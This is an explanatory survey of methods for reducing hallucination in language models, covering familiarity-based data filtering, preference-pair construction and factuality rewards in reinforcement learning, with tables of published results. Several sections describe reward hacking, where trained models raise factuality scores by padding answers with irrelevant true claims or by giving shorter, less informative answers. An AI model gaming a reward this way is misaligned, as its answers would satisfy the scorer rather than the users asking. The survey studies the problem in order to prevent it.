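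| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is always wrong, but some random samples are right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They tested it on questions about other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

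The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned every answer, and the Unknown questions had done real damage. A linear formula fits the test accuracy (in percent) well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

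$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. The same pattern appeared on seven types of question absent from the training data, so the harm extends beyond the subject of the unfamiliar examples. In the most extreme case, after 50 passes through a dataset of only Unknown questions, the model answered just 56% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly.

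Training on MaybeKnown questions gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown questions, the most familiar ones (40.5%), because the model got better at answering other questions it was unsure of. A filter that keeps only questions the model already answers perfectly is therefore too strict.

A developer can also keep the Unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". In a dataset that was half Unknown, this raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model answered. But the model answered only 58.7% of all the questions, so it got about 36% of them right instead of 43%, and about 22% wrong instead of 57%.

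### What a model learns from unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. A model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is a single distribution over responses:

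$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target for prompt $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply the mix of target responses in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

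They tested the prediction by training Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with three sets of labels. The model trained on the true answer to every question guessed wrongly more often as test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A control model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, also declined to answer some questions, but no more often when they were unfamiliar. Similarly, in a multiple-choice test, a model leaned towards B and C on unfamiliar questions when the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C.

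The choice of training examples also matters for detectors. Kang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict the factual score of a biography. They trained the first on labelled biographies by GPT-3.5, which could include true facts that Llama hadn't learned, and it scored biographies of unfamiliar people far too high. They trained the second on Llama's own biographies, where those about unfamiliar people mostly had errors and low scores, and it avoided this mistake. Reinforcement learning produced a model whose biographies were 53% accurate when the first detector supplied the reward, and 64% accurate when the second did.

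These experiments used older models, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short answers. They report that Meta applied the idea to Llama 3, aligning its instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pre-training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) presents evidence for a mechanism in which the names in newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared filtering training data for long responses by a model's internal representations with filtering it by reference documents. Models hallucinated least when trained on claims that their internal representations marked as true, which supports using familiarity even where a developer has documents to check against.

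### NOVA, a filter based on familiarity

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a filter that estimates how familiar a model is with an instruction and its target response. The model first writes ten responses to the instruction. The prompt includes a few worked examples to keep the responses in the right format.

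To measure familiarity with the instruction, NOVA takes the activations at the last token of each response. If the responses have similar meanings, these ten vectors should lie close together. NOVA treats them as samples from a normal distribution and computes its differential entropy, a measure of spread:

$$F_{\text{ins}}=\frac12\log\det\Sigma+\frac d2(\log 2\pi+1)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and $d$ is their dimension. A low value means that the model responds consistently. With ten vectors in thousands of dimensions, the determinant is exactly zero, so the formula needs a correction in practice, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

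To measure familiarity with the target response, NOVA groups the ten responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and finds the group that best matches the target. The score $F_{\text{res}}$ is that group's share of the ten responses. Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and seven responses name Belmopan while three name Punta Gorda. A target response that names Punta Gorda, the correct answer, scores 0.3, while one that names Belmopan scores 0.7. NOVA doesn't check whether the target is true, so it relies on the dataset's responses being correct.

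The familiarity score is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$, which rises when the responses agree with each other and with the target. (The ratio orders examples sensibly only if $F_{\text{ins}}$ is positive, which differential entropy doesn't guarantee.) NOVA ranks all the examples by this score and again by a quality score, which comes from a small model trained on 3,751 examples that language experts had revised. The amount of revision served as the measure of quality. NOVA averages the two ranks and keeps the top examples, typically 5% of the dataset.

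Si and colleagues tested the filter on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses by GPT-4. They trained Llama 3 8B on different selections of these examples and measured the factual precision of the biographies it wrote. They also measured how well it followed instructions on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers.

| Training examples | Factual precision | MT-Bench |
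|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5%, chosen by NOVA's quality score only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5%, chosen by Nuggets, another quality filter | 47.2% | 66.2 |
| 5%, chosen by NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| 5%, chosen by NOVA's familiarity score only | 55.6% | 48.6 |

Selecting examples by familiarity alone produced the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions. Combining familiarity with quality avoided that harm and kept about two-thirds of the gain in precision. The average number of claims per biography rose slightly, from 32.0 to 33.8, so the gain didn't come from writing less. NOVA also raised precision from 53.7% to 60.9% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

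Some of the improvement may come from training on less data. Three passes through 5% of the examples take a twentieth as many training steps as three passes through all of them, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts do most of their harm late in training. The main comparison doesn't include a random 5% of the examples, which would measure this effect, but one test of NOVA's settings is close to that. At a temperature of zero, the ten responses to an instruction are identical, so the familiarity score is much less informative. Training on the 5% of examples chosen that way gave a precision of 43.6%, only 1.7 points better than training on all of them. Most of NOVA's 8.6-point gain therefore seems to depend on which examples it picks. NOVA beat the best quality filter by a smaller margin of 3.3 points.

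The filter needs about 520,000 generated responses to score a dataset of this size. A developer can generate them in advance, and doing so doesn't slow the finished model, but the scores apply only to the model that wrote the responses.

### Filtering captions that are too detailed

Models that describe images have a similar problem. A training caption may mention an object too small for the model to make out. Imitating that caption teaches the model to keep adding detail after it has described everything it can see. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) addressed this by scoring how each example would affect a model's tendency to end its description.

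Their score uses the probability $p_i$ that an existing model assigns to ending the text at each position $i$. For a text that ends at position $N$, it is

$$\text{harm}=-\sum_{i<N}\log(1-p_i)+\log p_N$$

The sum grows when the text continues past points where the model would have stopped. The last term is low when the text ends earlier than the model predicted, and such examples are useful for teaching it to stop. For example, suppose a caption ends after its sixth sentence, and the model gave a 50% chance of stopping after the third sentence, 80% after the sixth and zero everywhere else. The harm score is then 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. A caption that ends at the first point where the model gave any chance of stopping, in this case 20%, scores −1.61. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores. Its purpose is to reduce hallucination, but it doesn't check whether captions are true.

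Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from the same starting point on several versions of its instruction data. They had each resulting model describe 500 photographs and compared the objects it mentioned with those in the photographs. The sentence-level hallucination rate is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The object-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and recall is the share of pictured objects that the captions mention.

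| Examples removed | Caption length | Sentence-level rate | Object-level rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Worst-scored 10% | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Worst-scored 20% | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Worst-scored 30% | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
| Random 20% | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Best-scored 20% | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

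The controls make this experiment more convincing than a simple comparison of filtered and unfiltered data. Removing a random 20% left the sentence-level rate unchanged, and removing the best-scored 20% made it much worse. The average length of the training texts hardly differed between versions, so the filter doesn't work just by removing long examples.

Much of the improvement still comes from shorter, less complete captions. After the worst 20% of examples were removed, the model's captions were a fifth shorter and its recall was 5.9 points lower. A shorter caption has fewer chances to include a mistake, which lowers the sentence-level rate even if each statement is no more reliable. The object-level rate, which corrects for this, also fell, but removing examples at random produced almost two-thirds of that drop. Removing 10% had no effect and removing 30% worked slightly less well than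 removing 20%, so the right amount to remove is hard to predict.

### Building preference pairs from a detector's scores

Filtering discards bad examples, but DPO can use them as rejected responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) showed how to create preference pairs without human labels. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person and computed the factual precision of each one with FActScore. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the more precise one as preferred, dropping ties. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or up to 12,960 for 288 people. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on all the sampled responses so that it would write in the right format.

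Another score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. If 14 answers were 1955 and six were 1953, the score would be 0.7. The biography's score was the average over its claims. This favors biographies that cover subjects on which the model's answers are consistent.

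| Model and training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 69.6% |
| With FActScore pairs | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81.2% |
| With confidence pairs | 9.7 | 2.4 | 81.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% |
| With FActScore pairs | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% |
| With confidence pairs | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

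The two kinds of pairs worked equally well on Llama 1 when judged by precision. But the model trained on confidence pairs gave almost four fewer correct claims than before training, while the one trained on FActScore pairs gave one more. FActScore also graded the results, which favours the model trained on its pairs. GPT-4 found that model's biographies more fluent than the fine-tuned model's in only 33 of 100 comparisons, against 75 for the model trained on confidence pairs.

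The gains were smaller for Llama 2 Chat, which had already been trained as a chatbot. Training on FActScore pairs raised its precision from 77.4% to 82.1%, but the number of correct claims per biography fell from 21.4 to 20.0.

### FLAME and the model's own responses

In these pairs, both responses come from the model being trained. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that this matters more than how accurate the preferred response is. They gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents, which made its biographies more accurate, then used those biographies as training examples and tested the trained models without retrieval.

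| Model | Factual precision | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better biographies over its own worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based biographies over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

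The retrieval-based biographies would have received high truth scores, but using them as the preferred responses in DPO left the model with a precision of 23.5%, compared with 35.7% after fine-tuning alone. The model seems to have learned to include the kind of detail that retrieval provides, without having access to retrieval. Kang and colleagues' account predicts this.

The FLAME method applies the lesson to a general assistant built on Llama 2 70B. The model first sorts 3,200 instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the creative and conversational instructions, the model learns to imitate responses written by people. For each factual instruction, it learns to imitate ten responses that the untuned model wrote after seeing five similar instructions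 with human responses. The model thus learns the format from people without imitating facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

Lin and colleagues used two sets of response pairs in the DPO stage. In the first, the preferred response was the one that the model itself rated higher, on a five-point scale, for following the instruction. The second covered only factual instructions and paired the most precise of four responses with the least precise, according to a retrieval-based detector. They dropped a pair from the second set if its responses differed by more than 0.5 in how well they followed the instruction.

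Standard training, with human responses and only instruction-following pairs, produced biographies with a precision of 42.3%. FLAME reached 47.9%, with slightly more correct claims (25.9 against 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5 against 35.0). GPT-4 preferred FLAME's responses to the standard model's 51.2% of the time on general instructions, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly make it worse at following them. When Lin and colleagues trained the standard model on factuality pairs alone, the preference rate dropped to 40.8%.

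On biographies, changing the fine-tuning targets added 4.0 points and the factuality pairs added another 1.6. The pairs helped more on factual questions from a general test set, where they added 4.8 points and the targets added 2.3. But FLAME didn't fully undo the effect of instruction tuning. The untuned model, given five sample biographies, had a precision of 53.1%, although it included only 15.3 correct claims.

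*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced FLAME's gain in precision, but not its finding that the gain came without a loss of helpfulness. It also confirmed that the released version of FactAlign, another factuality-trained model, improves on its base model.

### Why the responses in a pair need similar lengths

A pair can teach a model something quite different from what its builder intended. Suppose a model writes three biographies of Mary Wollstonecraft.

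| | Response | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mary Wollstonecraft was a British writer. | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| B | Mary Wollstonecraft was a British writer, born in London in 1759. She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), married William Godwin and died in 1798. | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| C | Mary Wollstonecraft was a British writer, born in Dublin in 1762. She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1790), married William Godwin and died in 1797. | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |

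The only error in B is the year of death, which should be 1797. C has the wrong birthplace, year of birth and publication date. Pairing every response with every other one, as Tian and colleagues did, gives the preferences A over B, A over C and B over C.

The pair of A and B trains the model to stop early. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and both responses begin with the same six words, so the terms for those words cancel in the DPO loss. The model can only reduce the loss by making the text more likely to end after "writer" and less likely to continue as B does. But five of the six claims in the rest of B are true. Over thousands of such pairs, the model would become more precise by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that earlier methods which optimised precision tended to produce shorter and less detailed responses.

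B and C are the same length and make claims about the same things, so the pair teaches the model to prefer London to Dublin, 1759 to 1762 and 1792 to 1790. A rule could keep this pair and drop the other two by requiring the lengths to differ by no more than 10% and the preferred response to have at least as many supported claims as the rejected one. Matching lengths isn't enough, because a response could follow "British writer" with 22 words of vague praise and still have a precision of 1.00. FLAME's limit on differences in instruction-following has a similar purpose, since a one-line biography would usually get a lower rating than a full one.

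Matching reduces the number of pairs, in this example from three to one, but this may matter little. When Lin and colleagues used every pair of responses that differed in precision by at least 0.2, rather than only the best and worst responses, the number of pairs rose from 3,315 to 5,126 but precision improved by only 0.1 points. Requiring a minimum difference also protects against detector errors. In a response with eight claims, one wrong verdict changes the precision by 0.125, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two responses with similar precision.

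A model trained on even the well-matched pair would learn one mistake, because B gives the wrong year of death and C gives the right one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with this by scoring each sentence and learning only from the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. It would ignore the second sentence of B, including its three true claims.

Preference pairs from other sources can conflict with the facts more directly, for example when people prefer a confident false response to a cautious true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) presents F-DPO, which corrects such pairs using a yes-or-no factuality label for each response.

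### The examples stay the same while the model changes

Filters and preference pairs both depend on scores from before training, which describe the model less accurately as it learns. After training on B and C, for example, the model might start writing that Wollstonecraft was born in Bath. No pair contains that error, so nothing in the data corrects it. DPO can also keep reducing its loss by making the rejected responses less probable, long after the model has stopped writing anything like them.

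Familiarity scores go out of date in the same way. An example that was unfamiliar at the start may be harmless once the model has learned related facts, and training can make the model less reliable on facts it used to know. A developer can score new responses after each round of training, but running the detector again each time takes more compute. Online reinforcement learning scores new responses at every step, and researchers who use it often take SFT and DPO as baselines.

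## Factuality scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

A model rewarded for factual precision can raise its score by becoming more truthful, by saying less, or by adding true statements the user didn't ask for. The last two are forms of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what its designers wanted. The published methods differ mainly in how they try to prevent reward hacking.

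### One training step

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason in writing before it answers, using a factuality reward. They used this reward because existing reasoning models did badly on facts. DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

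The model first went through supervised fine-tuning. It wrote ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts and learned to imitate the most precise one, which taught it the format. Reinforcement learning then used about 4,000 new prompts. Llama 4 had written all the prompts to resemble both real users' requests and questions that call for facts. Each step of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as "Who is Leon Wildes?"
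2. It writes a group of four responses, each with a reasoning passage and an answer.
3. VeriScore checks the claims in each answer against Google search results. It ignores the reasoning passage.
4. The original Llama 3.1 8B writes its own answer to the prompt, compares it with the new one and picks the better of the two.
5. A formula turns the claim counts and the judge's choice into a reward.
6. GRPO updates the model.

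The researchers used a variant of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Checking claims was the main practical obstacle because the original VeriScore took about 2 minutes per response, working through sentences and claims largely one after another. Meta's version cut the average to less than 5 seconds by doing the same work in parallel. It sends all the sentences to the extraction model together, runs the searches at the same time, and then verifies all the claims together. Llama 3.3 70B extracted and verified the claims on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as the researchers used to update the model being trained.

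### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

If $F$ is the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ is the total number of claims, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W$$

where $W$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 if it doesn't. Responses in the wrong format receive −1. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, but each extra claim adds less than the one before. The third is meant as a guard against irrelevant or unhelpful answers. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance, and Meta's main model used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$.

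The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also lowers the reward for very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50 on this term, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.90.

Suppose the model writes these four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Precision | $F/(T+1)$ | Judge's term | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
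| 1 claim, supported | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 20 relevant claims, 16 supported | 80% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.86 | +0.18 |
| 50 mostly off-topic claims, 45 supported | 90% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | +0.20 |
| 24 relevant claims, 12 supported | 50% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.20 |

The formula is better at discouraging very short answers than padding. The one-claim answer has perfect precision but a low reward, and would still score only 0.60 if the judge preferred it. The off-topic answer received the highest reward in the group even though it lost the comparison, so the update would reinforce it slightly more than the relevant answer with 16 supported claims. The relevant answer would receive the higher reward only if $\mu$ were above 0.12. Adding a bonus for detail with $\lambda=0.1$ would increase the off-topic answer's lead from 0.02 to 0.12.

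Meta's researchers saw this kind of padding in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### What the reward changed in Llama

The table shows averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

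| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised precision but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points, added 5.5 supported claims per response, and cut the number of unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8.

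DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO, but its win rate was much lower with GPT-4o as the judge. The two runs differed in more than the training method, because the GRPO reward included a relevance term and relevance played no role in choosing the DPO pairs. Each pair had the widest available gap in precision between two responses of similar length. When the researchers ran GRPO without the relevance term, its win rate was 43.5%. About two-thirds of GRPO's lead over DPO in win rate therefore came from the relevance term, and about a third from the switch to online training.

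The researchers tested five versions of the reward:

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

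The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Its answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this version over the one readers were more likely to find useful.

Results on Factory-Hard, one of the six sets, suggest that even the main model improved partly by changing what it wrote about. The set consists of difficult questions that people have checked. The original Llama had a precision of 22.2% on it, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. After training, Llama reached 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per response. Training on a few thousand other prompts can hardly have taught Llama more about obscure subjects than a model 80 times its size knows. More likely, it learned to keep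 to statements it could get right. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on this set 47.1% of the time, slightly less often than the original model's.

For the final tests, the researchers used the original VeriScore, which has different extraction and verification models from the training version. They also replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o. These changes make it less likely that the model learned only the quirks of one verifier. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure and search Google, and nobody checked the responses by hand.

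A model can still learn to pad its responses when the reward includes a relevance term, as the worked example suggests. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examined FactGRPO, a reward that also adds a factuality term to a relevance term. The average reward for a biography rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Such claims appeared in about two-fifths of long responses from every method that answers at length, so this reward isn't their only cause, but it doesn't discourage them.

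### Rewarding only responses without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of several terms with a binary reward. A response scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Most of the searching happens before training. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, whose responses contained checkable facts. For each request, they searched Google using the WildChat response and saved up to ten web pages, dropping requests with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search finds the eight passages in the saved pages that best match each new response. Qwen3-32B then reads the passages alongside the whole response and looks for contradictions. Because this method doesn't extract claims and check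 them separately, it can process two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time.

This rule favors short responses, because every extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting a document, a response with 20 claims scores 1 only 36% of the time, while one with 5 claims does so 77% of the time. The reward gives no credit for including more information, so the KL penalty has to keep the answers from shrinking.

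The binary reward also ignores claims that the documents don't mention, whereas VeriScore counts them as unsupported. Ignoring them avoids penalizing true but obscure facts, but it also leaves invented details unpenalized when none of the saved pages covers them.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with several methods. They measured long-form hallucination as the share of claims not supported by retrieved evidence. For short questions, they counted wrong answers when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of responses to general requests.

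| Training | Long-form hallucination | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Using a general quality judge's score as the reward made long responses less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1, which suggests that the judge gave much more weight to thoroughness. Many of the wrong short answers disappeared because the binary reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. The next section examines the consequences of this choice.

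On long responses, the binary reward beat VeriScore by only 3.1 points. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where the binary model lost almost nothing and the VeriScore model fell by 12.5 points. Two features of the experiment weaken this comparison. First, Chen and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward without a relevance term, so it resembles the precision-only version of Meta's reward, which also produced answers that a judge liked less. Meta's full reward would have been a fairer comparison. Second, they stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. This rule helps to explain why the binary model kept its abilities, but it evidently didn't protect the VeriScore model in the same way, since that model lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

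The binary reward had a clearer advantage on the smaller Qwen3-4B. It cut long-form hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore. It also raised the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 43.0, while VeriScore lowered it to 38.4.

The number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims that disappeared were false.

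That outcome depended on the KL penalty. In a separate comparison with a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run also used 0.001, apparently without the same problem, while Qwen3-4B used 0.003. The safe value seems to depend on the model and on when training stops, so a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

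Chen and colleagues also tested three rewards that lie between theirs and VeriScore:

- Turning the VeriScore result into a yes-or-no score with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of responses, because the score remained sensitive to style.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led to correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the verifier's taste for certain styles.

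A yes-or-no reward must therefore apply to the response as a whole, so that true claims can't make up for a false one.

With an all-or-nothing reward, every response to a difficult prompt may score 0, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. If the model writes an error-free response to a prompt only 1% of the time, a group of eight will contain at least one in about 8% of cases, and the other 92% provide no signal. A precision score would still distinguish a response with two errors from one with ten. Similarly, Chen and colleagues decided against building DPO pairs with the binary score because too many prompts gave responses with identical scores.

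### Specifying what an answer should contain

Neither kind of reward defines what a complete answer contains. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so with a rubric for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists and marked each point as required or optional. The required points are worth up to 0.8 in total. The optional points are worth up to 0.2 and count only if the answer covers every required point. For a question with five required and two optional points, an answer that covers four required points scores 0.64, and an answer that covers all five plus one optional point scores 0.90.

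Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train two models with different rewards but the same prompts and settings. The strict reward was 1 if a judge found every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. This is harsher than the binary reward of Chen and colleagues, which penalises only contradictions. They also adapted Meta's reward by replacing its precision term with the strict score, and keeping the bonuses for detail and relevance. Their own combined reward was

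$$R=0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$$

where $G$ is the strict score, $C$ is the rubric score and $W$ is again 1 if a judge prefers the response to the untrained model's. A response with one unsupported sentence can still earn up to half the maximum.

| Reward | Fully supported responses | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, untrained** | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
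| Strict | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Adapted from Meta | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained** | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Strict | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Adapted from Meta | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
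| Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

The strict reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported responses, but both models left out more of what the questions asked for. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Adding the bonuses from Meta's formula, at a weight of 0.1 each, did little to stop the shrinking, and this model's answers still had fewer than half as many factual sentences as before. On Qwen, the same bonuses restored the length of the answers but not the missing content. Rewarding rubric coverage alone instead filled responses with unsupported statements.

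The share of fully supported responses favours short answers, so it understates the gain from the combined reward. Most of the strict reward's apparent advantage on FACTS Grounding, where answers must rest on a supplied document, came from shorter answers. After training with the strict reward, 81% of Qwen's responses were fully supported, and responses averaged 4.6 factual sentences. With the combined reward, 58% were fully supported, and responses averaged about 15 factual sentences. If errors occur independently across sentences, 4.4% of sentences contain an error with the strict reward and 3.5% with the combined one, down from 8.3% before training.

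The coverage gains should be treated with some caution, because the same judging instructions were used for both the reward and the test. The creative-writing results are more independent. None of the rewards helped Qwen write biographies from memory, and the share of its responses that were fully supported fell from about 10% to less than 1%. With the reward adapted from Meta, the share of the DeepSeek model's biographies that were fully supported rose from zero to 16% according to one judge and 41% according to another. Those biographies had only three to five factual sentences, compared with about 13 before training.

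### Rewards for single sentences and statements

A score for a whole response doesn't show the model which parts were wrong. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so it can reinforce the one false claim in a biography along with the nine true ones.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, instead score each sentence of a model's reasoning. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), gives a sentence 1 if the supplied evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, as with remarks such as "Wait". The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for true sentences in a response with a negative advantage and for false sentences in a response with a positive one. For example, if a response with a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.8, a true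 sentence in its reasoning gets +0.8.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Reinforcement learning in general could account for much of these gains. Stronger evidence for FSPO is that it also beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, as well as a version that added the factuality score to the response's reward but left the advantages unchanged. That comparison used a harder mathematics test and HaluEval, which asks a model to recognise a correct answer, so it provides little evidence about whether the model's own long responses became more accurate.

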